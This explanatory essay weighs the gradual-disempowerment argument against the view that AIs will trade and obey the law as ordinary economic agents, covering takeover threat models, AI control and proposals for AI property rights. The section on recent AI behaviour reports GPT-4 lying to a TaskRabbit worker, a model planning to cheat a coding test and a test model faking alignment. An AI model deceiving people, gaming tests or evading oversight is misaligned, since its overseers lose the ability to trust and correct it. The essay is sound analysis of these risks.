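# Could peaceful, law-abiding AIs still leave humans without power? Gradual disempowerment and the view of AIs as normal economic agents

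## What is the disagreement about?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated seizure of power by AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI ever plots against anyone. A group of forecasters is more optimistic. They expect AI to take over nearly all human work and think this would be mostly good, because AIs would trade, own things and obey the law much as people and companies do, and humans would grow rich alongside them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues can accept almost all of this and still hold that humans would end up with little say in such a world.

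### The forecast and the reply

The forecast starts from broad automation, in which AI replaces human labour across the whole economy rather than only speeding up AI research. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) turns this into a business plan. The founders' company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems practise ordinary jobs, along with tests and training data, and its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". They measure the market by workers' total pay, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the US and around $60 trillion worldwide. They bet that most of the value of AI will come from routine work, and they say that automating all of it could bring vast abundance and much higher standards of living. However, Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't expect AI to do literally everything a remote worker does until around 2045,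 and Tamay Besiroglu guessed somewhat sooner.

Matthew Barnett, the third founder, had already described in April 2024 how he expected "unaligned" AIs, meaning AIs with goals that humans do not share, to behave. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of his short posts, he wrote that he expected them to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He did not expect any single AI to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. This report uses "the normal-agents view" to mean the expectation that advanced AIs will work, trade and own property within existing law.

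The normal-agents view holds that an AI takeover by force, fraud or coordinated betrayal is unlikely, because AIs would mostly do better by trading with people than by robbing them. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that honest AIs could still leave humans without power, because institutions would have less reason to serve people whose work they no longer needed.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the problem as potentially very important but its likelihood as very uncertain. Some versions of "disempowerment", according to the profile, could look like a utopia managed by benevolent AIs.

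### How people hold power now

Most adults influence the world around them through their work, property, votes and spending. Each of these gives them some leverage, which is the ability to win concessions because others would lose something if they stopped cooperating. Nurses can strike, customers can boycott a shop, voters can remove a politician from office, and shareholders can sell their shares or vote out the board.

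Two figures show roughly how much the present economy depends on people. The first is the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, with the rest going to the owners of capital and land. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of GDP in the United States and call it remarkably stable over more than a century. The second is US consumer spending, which they put at around 70% of GDP. They consulted the data for both figures in 2024. In April 2025, the Mechanize founders put US pay at $18 trillion a year, which is also about 60% of that year's US output of roughly $30 trillion.

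The first percentage divides GDP by who earns the money and the second by who spends it, so they should not be added together. Together they describe an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. In the paper's example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a cup of coffee out of self-interest, and the customer can buy it mainly because she too does useful work. The system therefore appears to meet her needs, although nobody designed it to. Money is only a loose measure of influence, though. A pensioner earns no wage but still votes, and labour's share of GDP could be 60% in either a democracy or a dictatorship.

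The critique depends on a distinction between two ways an institution comes to serve people. Explicit alignment is deliberate human steering, for example by voting, boycotts or regulation. Implicit alignment happens when an institution serves people because it needs them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or audience. A government may pay for schools because voters demand them, which is explicit alignment, or because its industries need literate workers, which is implicit. In practice the two mix, and it is hard to tell how much of a school budget is due to each. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that people underestimate how much implicit alignment contributes, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

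Ownership fits this scheme less well than work does. A landlord or shareholder draws an income whether or not anyone needs her labour, so the optimists rely heavily on property in their case. But she still needs courts and police that will enforce her title.

### Two degrees of losing power

"Disempowerment" can refer to very different futures. In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected that the word did not distinguish other futures from one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but enjoy a high standard of living. Kulveit and his co-authors do make such a distinction in their 2025 paper.

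In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich or grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks. Suppose humans earn all the income in a $100 economy, and AI then expands the economy to $10,000 while the human share falls to 5%. Humans now have $500, five times as much as before, but they direct only a twentieth of economic activity. Growth would be strong throughout, and the paper warns that this prosperity could hide the shift in power.

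In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, however large the economy is. In the same invented example, if AI businesses bid up the price of land, energy and food to twenty times the old level, the $500 buys a quarter of the necessities that $100 used to buy. Kulveit and colleagues also apply both terms to states, where relative disempowerment leaves people voting in elections that decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment threatens their liberty.

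*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the relative version as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources to ends of its own choosing. Someone who cares chiefly about living standards can see the same scenario as a success. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "disempowerment" for both a loss of control and a fall in living standards.

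### Who owns the AIs?

Arguments about human wealth after automation often fail to separate two cases. In the first, humans own the AIs. An AI is property, like a factory, and whatever it earns goes to the person, company or government that owns it. Labour's share of income falls as AIs replace workers, but all output still belongs to humans or human institutions, at least on paper. The obvious worry is that a small number of owners could collect nearly all of it. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that worry and add another, which is that AIs may work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to oversee. The AIs would then make the decisions even though the owners still legally own them.

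If AIs owned themselves, they could refuse jobs, demand wages and keep what they earned. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed a future of roughly this kind. He expected AI agents capable of long-term planning to appear in about a decade. Some would be unaligned, and people would at first control all of them and could modify them or shut them down at will. He wrote that controls on AIs have their place, but he wanted the law eventually to offer AIs many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. He did not propose a right to steal or kill.

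Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, has worked out the fullest version of this view. In *The case for AI property rights*, he pictures humans as "pure rentiers", people who live on income from assets and do no work. He argues that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to expropriate humans (take their property without full payment, by force or by law), because doing so would weaken every owner's property rights, including their own. On the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*), he said humans could own land, the companies that exist today, the suppliers of chips and data, and even the firms that make AIs, or "basically anything except AI". He compared this with the abolition of slavery, after which former slaveholders kept their other property.

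Assadi would reserve these rights for AIs with fairly consistent goals that persist across situations, and he told Filan that it made no sense to give them to current systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus. In an earlier proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AIs pay humans for useful labour, which would leave people some leverage as workers. Assadi's proposal does not rely on AIs wanting to hire humans.

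Legal ownership may also differ from actual control. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", and they cite earlier speculation about automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. Such a company could have human shareholders but no human who understands or directs what it does. For this reason, they want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital.

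Confusing the cases makes weak arguments look strong. "Humans will own the machines, so the gains will be ours" answers the critics only if AIs remain property, and even then it does not specify which humans. "AIs will respect property because they have some" works only if AIs can own things. The optimists do not always say which case they mean. Barnett and colleagues wrote only about automating labour in their launch statement and did not mention AI rights, although Barnett had argued for those rights at length only a few months earlier.

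### How the dispute came about

Barnett posted his case for AI freedom on 6 December 2024, arguing mainly on practical grounds that a legal framework for AIs would make humans safer. In a sequel on 8 January 2025, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questioned the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* also came out in January 2025.

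Kulveit and his co-authors were responding to stories of sudden takeover, and only later did other people use their argument against the automation optimists. Their introduction names the two scenarios that dominated discussion of AI risk at the time: deliberate misuse by humans, and misaligned systems that strike abruptly, perhaps after a period of deception. They added a third, in which humans lose power gradually. Their reference list has no entry under Barnett or Erdil, and Mechanize did not yet exist. The argument also applies to the optimists' view because it doesn't require hostile AI. Showing that AIs will probably not rebel answers the takeover stories but doesn't answer this argument.

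Mechanize launched on 17 April 2025. Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett had all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress. Their move from forecasting automation to promoting it angered some people who worry about AI risk. Fortune quoted the director of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor.

In an interview around the time of the launch, Patel, an investor in the company, pressed the founders on whether humans might see that AIs outmatched them and settle for meagre concessions without a fight. Besiroglu answered that a peaceful process was much less worrying, and that people could benefit from a far larger economy even while AIs increasingly determined what happened in the world. Erdil went further and asked whether biological humans should expect to make all the important decisions forever, with or without AI. Neither denied that control might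 pass to AIs, and their disagreement with the critics is largely about whether that would be bad.

Assadi returned to safety in an essay he last edited on 3 January 2026, and his conversation with Filan appeared on 15 February. By then he was defending a world in which humans contribute no labour, the situation the 2025 paper had warned about.

AI agents were still some distance from that world when these people described it. In April 2025 the Mechanize founders called current models unreliable, weak at handling long contexts and unable to carry out long plans "without going off the rails". Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of that year, but noted that this is hardly anybody's whole job. At the start of 2026 Assadi judged that the best models beat almost all employees of leading technology companies at competitive programming but could not yet fully replace a junior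 developer, and still had trouble with online shopping and flight bookings. Models have improved since, so his list of failures describes the models of that time. His explanation may hold for longer. He argued that an AI can have one skill but lack others that usually accompany it in a person, so he expects machines to enter the economy gradually, through a long period of working alongside people.

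## Why do some forecasters expect AIs to behave like ordinary economic agents?

The normal-agents view allows for AIs that don't share human values, and Barnett expects that many won't. He and the other Mechanize founders think an AI with odd goals of its own would still usually get more of what it wants by working and trading than by stealing or fighting. They have several reasons, and at least two of them are hard to reconcile.

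### Joining the economy

Takeover stories often begin inside one AI company, whose models learn to do AI research, improve themselves, and surpass everyone else within months. An AI that became powerful this way would have depended little on the wider economy and might lose little by abandoning it. Optimists doubt that AI will improve so abruptly, which is partly why they expect AIs to behave like ordinary economic agents.

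Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also thought that better AI software depends on ideas, data and computing power for experiments, so a company with many times more ideas would soon run short of data and computing power. He admitted that these arguments "are not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. Otherwise he expected no great acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, because only a fast-growing economy could supply enough chips and data.

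Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also had to change.

On this account, AIs would spend years trading with existing businesses and working for them before becoming strong enough to threaten anyone. Patel relayed a question from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about when a robot economy would have more physical power than humans. Erdil asked why anyone should picture a separate AI economy. Besiroglu thought it would be much more efficient for AIs to use existing supply chains and markets than to "set up shop on some island somewhere".

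AIs that joined the economy for this reason would still need a reason to leave its other members alone once they dominated it. Erdil conceded that AIs would eventually drive most of the economy and that, if they all decided to take over, they probably could. But he said the United States could probably invade Guatemala too, and doesn't because the gain would be small. AIs would have developed under norms and rules that help everyone coordinate, and breaking those rules would have drawbacks. An AI population that already received almost all income would also gain little by taking the rest. In the invented economy of the previous section, where humans receive $500 out of $10,000, seizing their share would raise the AIs' income by about 5%, so a war would be worth fighting only if it cost less than that.

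The argument that a takeover looks pointless gets stronger as humans' share of the economy shrinks. It depends on humans having already lost most of their economic weight, which is relative disempowerment. It is weakest in the middle of the transition, when AIs might be strong enough to take over and humans would still own most of the wealth.

Patel's historical examples come from roughly that stage. The Spanish in the Americas relied on local labour for their silver mines, and the East India Company relied on Indian workers and could have gone on trading with the Mughals. Both worked within the existing economy and still conquered it. Erdil accepted that these cases belong in the comparison and did not try to explain them. His own reasoning suggests one difference, that the Company had far more to gain by conquest because it did not already collect most of India's income. This difference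 would be reassuring only if the AIs' income grew at least as fast as their power.

A related argument applies even to a hostile superintelligence. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) assumes a greedy AI that does not share human goals and shows that it may still stop short of taking everything. If humans can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much each AI takes. If a single AI has them trapped, it profits from their future output, so it taxes them as a rational autocrat would rather than ruining them. If the AI has no long-term stake, people can withhold what they have yet to produce, so it does better to trade on credit than to steal. Humans are worse off in each case than in the one before. All three cases depend on humans producing something the AI wants, and a later section discusses whether they would.

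### Would AIs act together?

Erdil also doubted that "all AIs" is a natural group. He asked Patel why the young people in an economy don't band together against everyone else. Erdil and Barnett developed the idea in a 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, where Barnett pointed out that societies almost never have wars between men and women, and that people can be divided in countless other ways that don't lead to war. He thought that people who predict a war between humans and AIs had hardly tried to show why those would be the two sides. Humans and AIs might each split into factions, with some humans and AIs forming alliances.

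Patel replied to Erdil that AIs may be copies of one another and can deal with each other more easily than with people. Young people who wanted to revolt against the old would have to find one another and work out whom to trust, while copies of one model might start with the same goals and a good idea of how the others will reason. Young people also have parents and expect to grow old, so they have a stake in how the old are treated. AIs might not have a similar stake in how humans are treated.

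His other reply was that rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily help the weak. Hernán Cortés had to interrupt his campaign to fight a Spanish fleet that had come to arrest him, and the Native Americans still lost. Erdil agreed that AIs could coordinate, and said the biggest argument against it was the preferences of the AIs people could already observe.

If he is right to doubt that AIs would share a common cause, a disaster that requires every AI to join a plot is less likely. But that doesn't give humans a share of whatever the AIs compete over. For example, two AI-run firms competing for the same land may both be willing to outbid the people living on it.

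### Why differing values need not lead to war

A common argument for AI takeover is that AIs will have different goals from humans and will therefore come into conflict with them. Barnett and Erdil object that scholars of war rarely reason like this. Countries always have different goals, yet they are usually at peace. Barnett appealed to the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 explained war between rational opponents as a failure of bargaining.

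Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. The stronger country can expect 60 from war (70 minus 10) and the weaker 20 (30 minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting, because they share the 20 that war would have destroyed.

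To explain a war, then, we have to explain why the two sides failed to reach the bargain. They may misjudge their strength. If the stronger country puts its chances at 90% and the weaker puts its own at 50%, they expect 80 and 40 from war, a total of 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal. A country that will be much stronger next year can promise to respect today's border, but its neighbour has no reason to believe the promise and may prefer to fight now. Barnett added sacred values as a third cause, since a nation that regards some land as holy won't sell it at any price.

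Erdil concluded from this list that training AIs to resemble humans could make them more warlike, because humans overrate their chances in war and treat some things as non-negotiable. Barnett agreed, and recalled that training GPT-4 on human feedback had made it worse at judging how likely it was to be right.

They also thought that an AI's attitude to risk matters more than the content of its goals. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips might value the logarithm of their number, so that going from one million to two million is worth as much to it as going from two million to four million. Such an AI would be reluctant to take a gamble that could leave it with nothing. An AI that loved risk could be dangerous even with admirable goals. Erdil said he did not know whether anyone had studied how risk-averse AIs are.

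Bargaining theory is less reassuring than Barnett and Erdil suggest, because the commitment problem applies fairly well to humans and AIs. If AIs are weak now and will be strong later, humans have a reason to strike early, and AIs have a reason to expect it. This is true even if neither side has sacred values or bad judgement.

The peaceful settlement that the theory predicts can also be very bad for the weaker party, because the division depends on who would have won a war. If the stronger side's chance of winning in the example above rises to 99% and the cost of war falls to 1 for each side, the stronger side will accept nothing less than 98, so the weaker side gets at most 2. Patel mentioned the Opium Wars. A deal with Britain may have been better for China than more fighting, but it was not better than never having met the British Empire. As the previous section described, he had also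 warned that humans might accept meagre concessions.

A commenter on Barnett's post about AI freedom objected to the idea of negotiated settlement. The commenter imagined an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it was doing business with, and that had a 40% chance of being caught if it released one. The AI could instead offer not to release the pandemic in return for the money. Both sides would prefer this to the pandemic, but it is extortion, and another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. An AI that could profit from committing a crime in secret may also be unable to threaten it openly.

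### Giving AIs something to lose

Barnett's practical argument for AI freedom is that it would change AIs' incentives. He expected the first AIs with long-term plans of their own to be too weak to take over the world. As long as their owners could shut them down, AIs with unwelcome goals would have good reason to hide those goals. The AI control agenda, which Barnett associated with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, aims to stop such AIs from escaping or subverting safety measures. Barnett feared that relying on control alone would start an arms race in which people monitored AIs more closely and AIs got better at deceiving them.

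An AI with legal rights could state its goals openly and bargain for them. Barnett illustrated this with the paperclip example. An AI of roughly human ability that stole or committed fraud would risk prison or deactivation, and deactivation would stop it from making paperclips. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips instead. Barnett thought granting AIs legal rights would have little downside if alignment turned out to be easy, because AIs that shared human goals could give their income back to people.

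The same critic compared this to giving burglars money so that they needn't sneak in at night. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it has a reason to look for a way to get it. An AI can make more paperclips if it is allowed to own property, and still more if it is also allowed to start pandemics. Barnett replied that laws could be written so that the vast majority of AIs, though not all, would do better by obeying them. He excluded AIs that value theft for its own sake. The critic also argued that human societies depend on more than incentives, because nearly everyone has a strong desire to fit in, which AIs may lack. Barnett's reply doesn't address this. If people obey the law largely out of habit and conscience, their good behaviour is poor evidence of what incentives alone can achieve.

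Barnett cited a draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), in which a law professor and a philosopher model the incentives as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can "attack", which means trying to disable the other for good, or "ignore" the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the courts and police will back the company. The AI can foresee this. In each cell of the table below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

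| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in either case, and the same holds for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to fear.

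Humans might give AIs only protective rights, such as a right against deletion, and still make them work for humans. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer. Humans who exploit an obedient AI now get 3,500 rather than 5,000, and the AI gets 1,500 rather than nothing. The AI then prefers obedience to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer exploitation to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this peace is fragile. If exploiting an obedient AI yields 3,999 in total instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, since every improvement leaves humans with less.

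Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a seller who delivers goods and a buyer who pays for them. If both keep the deal, each gets a payoff of 3. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither will risk the deal and each gets only 1. If the seller can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both prefer to keep the deal. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power and use it for its own purposes.

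A contract that simply banned attacks would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. Small contracts help because the players can repeat them. An attack pays once and ends the game, whereas honest trade pays 3 every round. After 1,667 rounds the total passes 5,000, and the game looks like this:

| With contract rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
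| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The AIs need two more rights for their contracts to be worth having. If they had no property rights, anyone could confiscate what they earned. If they couldn't sue over harm (under tort law), a customer could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted worse terms. Corporations already have all three rights, though nobody thinks they share human values.

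*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that each AI should own its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. This would also protect AIs from one another, giving them a reason to maintain the arrangement even if they had nothing to fear from people.

Salib and Goldstein support their model with evidence about trade between humans. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that commerce can calm conflict between human groups, but they don't cover a case in which one side's abilities keep growing far beyond the other's.

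In their model, contract rights create a peaceful outcome but don't remove the violent one. Trade is the best reply to trade, but attack is still the best reply to attack, because it yields 1,000 while trading yields nothing. Each side therefore has to trust the other to choose peace. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses the game as a model of relations between humans and AIs, and finds that the grounds for trust are currently missing. Developers can't read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to think that humans are looking after their welfare, and an AI has no remedy when humans break their promises. Legal rights would provide a remedy, but they wouldn't make an AI's goals easier to read.

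The case for trade also depends on the players being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than present ones, and write that including it would in general just require more rounds. But if each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each totals only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. That may be easy to satisfy if the rounds are daily deals, but it is harder if an AI expects its owner to replace it soon. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game must also have no known end, because in a final round an attack yields 5,000 and a trade yields 3.

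The model also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. This is closer to Patel's picture than to Erdil's. If Erdil is right that AIs have no common cause, then peace has to hold with each of many AIs separately, and Barnett's critic observed that a tiny fraction of defectors could cause a catastrophe. It is therefore hard for the optimists to rely fully on both disunity among AIs and a bargain with AIs as a whole.

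Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AIs, which could do damage but wouldn't be certain to win a conflict with humans. They also say AI rights would stop protecting people once humans had nothing left to sell, but they think human work could still be worth buying even after AIs surpass people at everything. The section after next examines that claim.

### How AI systems have behaved so far

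Erdil called AI preferences his biggest reason for optimism, referring to systems that anyone could use in 2025. On the podcast with Barnett, he said GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more altruistic, thoughtful and careful than the median person, and Barnett agreed. They recalled an old illustration in which an AI asked to fill a cauldron destroys the world to be slightly surer that the cauldron is full. Nothing like that had happened, and they thought people who used to worry about it should change their minds at least a little.

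Patel responded by citing OpenAI research in which a model given a coding problem planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat the test. Erdil compared this to giving students an exam with the answers printed on the back. Salib and Goldstein are more worried by the evidence, and cite experiments in which models deceived people, or hid their aims during safety tests, when this served their goals.

In one case that Salib and Goldstein describe, GPT-4 had to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to help it pass an online test that keeps out robots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, drew human players into alliances and then broke them. Anthropic also deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude, which decided during testing to pretend to be aligned until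 it had passed every evaluation.

GPT-4 was carrying out a task set by its testers, CICERO was playing a game in which players often betray one another, and Anthropic had deliberately given its Claude model unwanted goals. None of them was trying to gain power. Still, GPT-4 lied to a stranger to complete its task, so these cases are evidence against treating a chatbot's politeness as a sign that agents will obey the law. They are weaker evidence about Barnett's legal proposal, because these systems had no property or legal standing to lose.

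The gradual disempowerment critique by Kulveit and his co-authors does not rely on such cases and applies even if every AI obeys the law.

Some lawyers who want to fit AIs into the legal system have already addressed the objection that law-abiding AIs could leave humans without power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AIs act through a special kind of corporation. It accepts that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, but argues that humans will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out, however, that AI agents already write some of the law and will write more of it, so AIs may increasingly help to make the rules they obey.

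## How could humans lose control if every AI obeys the law?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control through a series of lawful steps. For example, a firm can legally replace its accountants with AI, a competitor can copy it, and a minister can take all her advice from software.

### The argument in six premises

Their paper makes six core claims, which in shortened form run as follows. The labels in italics are this report's.

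1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. *(Empirical.)*
2. They do so because people deliberately steer them and because they rely on human work and thought. *(The distinction is conceptual. How much each part contributes is empirical.)*
3. If they rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken, and their results may drift away from what people want. *(Close to a conceptual truth for implicit alignment, since a pressure that comes from need ends when the need ends. Empirical for explicit alignment.)*
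4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AIs may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. *(Empirical.)*
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. *(Empirical.)*
6. If they fail together, humans will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and this would be an existential catastrophe. *(A forecast, followed by a judgement of value.)*

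"Existential catastrophe" here means any permanent loss of humanity's potential, even if everyone survives. The six premises don't include the claim that the loss would be permanent, so that part of the conclusion needs separate support.

The third premise depends on a condition, and Kulveit and his co-authors give several reasons to expect it to be met. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers of humans must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. And once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes replacement more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, when people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AIs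 working alone. Some people would still be hard to replace during that stage.

Kulveit and his co-authors quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals go through faster. Eventually these companies form a closed "production web", with no human workers or customers whose welfare affects their profits, and every contract in the web could be valid. Critch's personal estimate is a roughly 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and then dies out, but few of the steps in that estimate can be measured.

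### One institution, two reasons to serve people

In public schools, the earlier example, explicit alignment comes from parents voting for smaller classes and teachers striking over pay. Implicit alignment comes from employers needing staff who can read, the finance ministry needing productive taxpayers, and the army needing capable recruits. Kulveit and colleagues think needs like these pushed even autocracies, where explicit alignment is weaker, to invest in education, and that this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

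Suppose AI does nearly all the work, but elections continue and no schools close. Employers stop lobbying for the education budget because they no longer hire school leavers. The finance ministry no longer expects later taxes to repay the cost of a child's education. Teachers also lose some of their direct influence, because a strike achieves less if AI tutors can take the classes. Parents can still vote for school funding, but they no longer have the support of employers and the finance ministry, their most powerful allies.

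The schools might still improve, because a richer state could easily afford them and teachers would no longer have to prepare students for the job market. The argument is only that fewer powerful people would have a selfish reason to pay for schools, and that voters would have to replace that lost support.

### Why the failures would spread

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions would correct failing ones, for example through government regulation of markets. One reason is that institutions can use their influence over one another to promote any values. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway legislators and public attitudes to smoking. Governments have used their control over information to justify seizing their citizens' property. An AI company can lobby by the same legal means as a charity, and with more money.

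The same incentives also act on every institution at once, so nobody has to organise the change. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits. States compete over AI for economic and military reasons. People with AI partners want less disapproval from others. Each pressure grows as AI systems improve.

Kulveit and his co-authors also warn that using one institution to fix another can shift the burden onto the first. Their main example is redistribution. In the invented country below, the state taxes all income at 30%. Automation triples output but cuts wages to a tenth of their previous level, and the government responds by paying every citizen an income.

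| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 6 |
| Profits | 40 | 294 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 1.8 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 88.2 |
| Payments to citizens | 0 | 60 |
| Left for other public spending | 30 | 30 |

At first this looks like a complete success. Workers used to take home 42 after tax and now receive 64.2, nearly all of it from the state. The government still has 30 for its other spending.

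But citizens now depend on the government far more than it depends on them. Before automation, a general strike would have cost the treasury the 18 it collected from wages and most of the tax on profits too, because the factories would have stopped. After automation, a strike costs it at most 1.8 out of 90, or 2% of its revenue, while citizens lose 93% of their income if the government stops its payments. A finance minister who wants more revenue now has good reason to please the AI companies and very little reason to invest in citizens' skills. Nobody has broken a law, and the policy did what voters wanted.

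Citizens in this country can still vote, and those who live on state payments have a strong motive to do so. Pensioners in many democracies defend their pensions very well. So the state won't necessarily stop supporting people who come to rely on it. But citizens then depend heavily on elections that work, at a time when governments may also need their cooperation less in other ways. A later section discusses this.

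Each way voters might protect themselves relies on an institution that is also under pressure. They could give elections more power over the state, but then whatever shapes public opinion would gain power too. If AI-made media start to mislead voters, the state could regulate the media, but it would then have more control over what voters believe.

Kulveit later used the phrase "shell game" for a habit he saw among people who discuss the problem. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), one reader explained it as a version of the bystander effect, in which a specialist in one area assumes that the solution will come from another area she knows less well. Another reader found the paper's examples too small and local, and wanted Kulveit to work through detailed scenarios, such as what the state might look like in five years. This complaint is fair, because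 the redistribution example shows how leverage could change hands but not how a real government would then behave.

### Kulveit's replies to the optimists

Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* (2025) collects reactions to the launch of Mechanize, including two from Kulveit. Kulveit thought that automating the whole economy as soon as possible, with no sensible solution to gradual disempowerment, was reckless in the same way as building superintelligence as soon as possible with no plan for alignment. He also disagreed with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed Mechanize as a step towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Kulveit thought that what the company wanted to create would complement raw machine intelligence. If training on simulated jobs lets a clever model do useful work, a cleverer model becomes worth more, and AI companies have more reason to race to build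 one.

The first reply calls for a plan but does not try to show that automation without one would end badly. It does identify a gap in the launch statement, which did not explain why governments and markets would keep serving people whose work they did not need.

Kulveit made a longer case in an essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) He thinks economists describe a transformed world with models whose hidden assumptions hold only in today's world. He criticizes two economists by name, Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell, but much of the criticism also applies to the automation optimists.

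Economic models count only humans as consumers. If AIs own capital and have goals, their spending should count as consumption too. An economy could then grow quickly while producing less and less for people. The models also take human wants as given. Kulveit compares humans among much more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants just by pointing out consequences. Satisfying people's preferences would be a poor measure of success if AIs had largely shaped those preferences.

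He makes a similar point about property. A property right is often a row in a database that a company or a state maintains, and it is worth something only while somebody with power enforces it. Economists who assume that property is secure are therefore assuming that those in power will keep enforcing it. Finally, economists separate labour, which nobody can own, from capital, which people own and produce in quantity. AIs don't clearly fit either category, because they might multiply like machines and make decisions like workers.

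Kulveit ends by asking economists whether the AIs in their models are agents, how those AIs consume, whether they own capital, and what system of government goes with the economy. Barnett, Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein handle the first three questions better than most economists, because they treat AIs as agents that own things and spend money. They are weaker on government. They rely on courts to enforce human and AI property rights alike, but say less about why those courts would stay independent. An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay largely agreed with it, and added that journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so cautious papers are much easier to publish.

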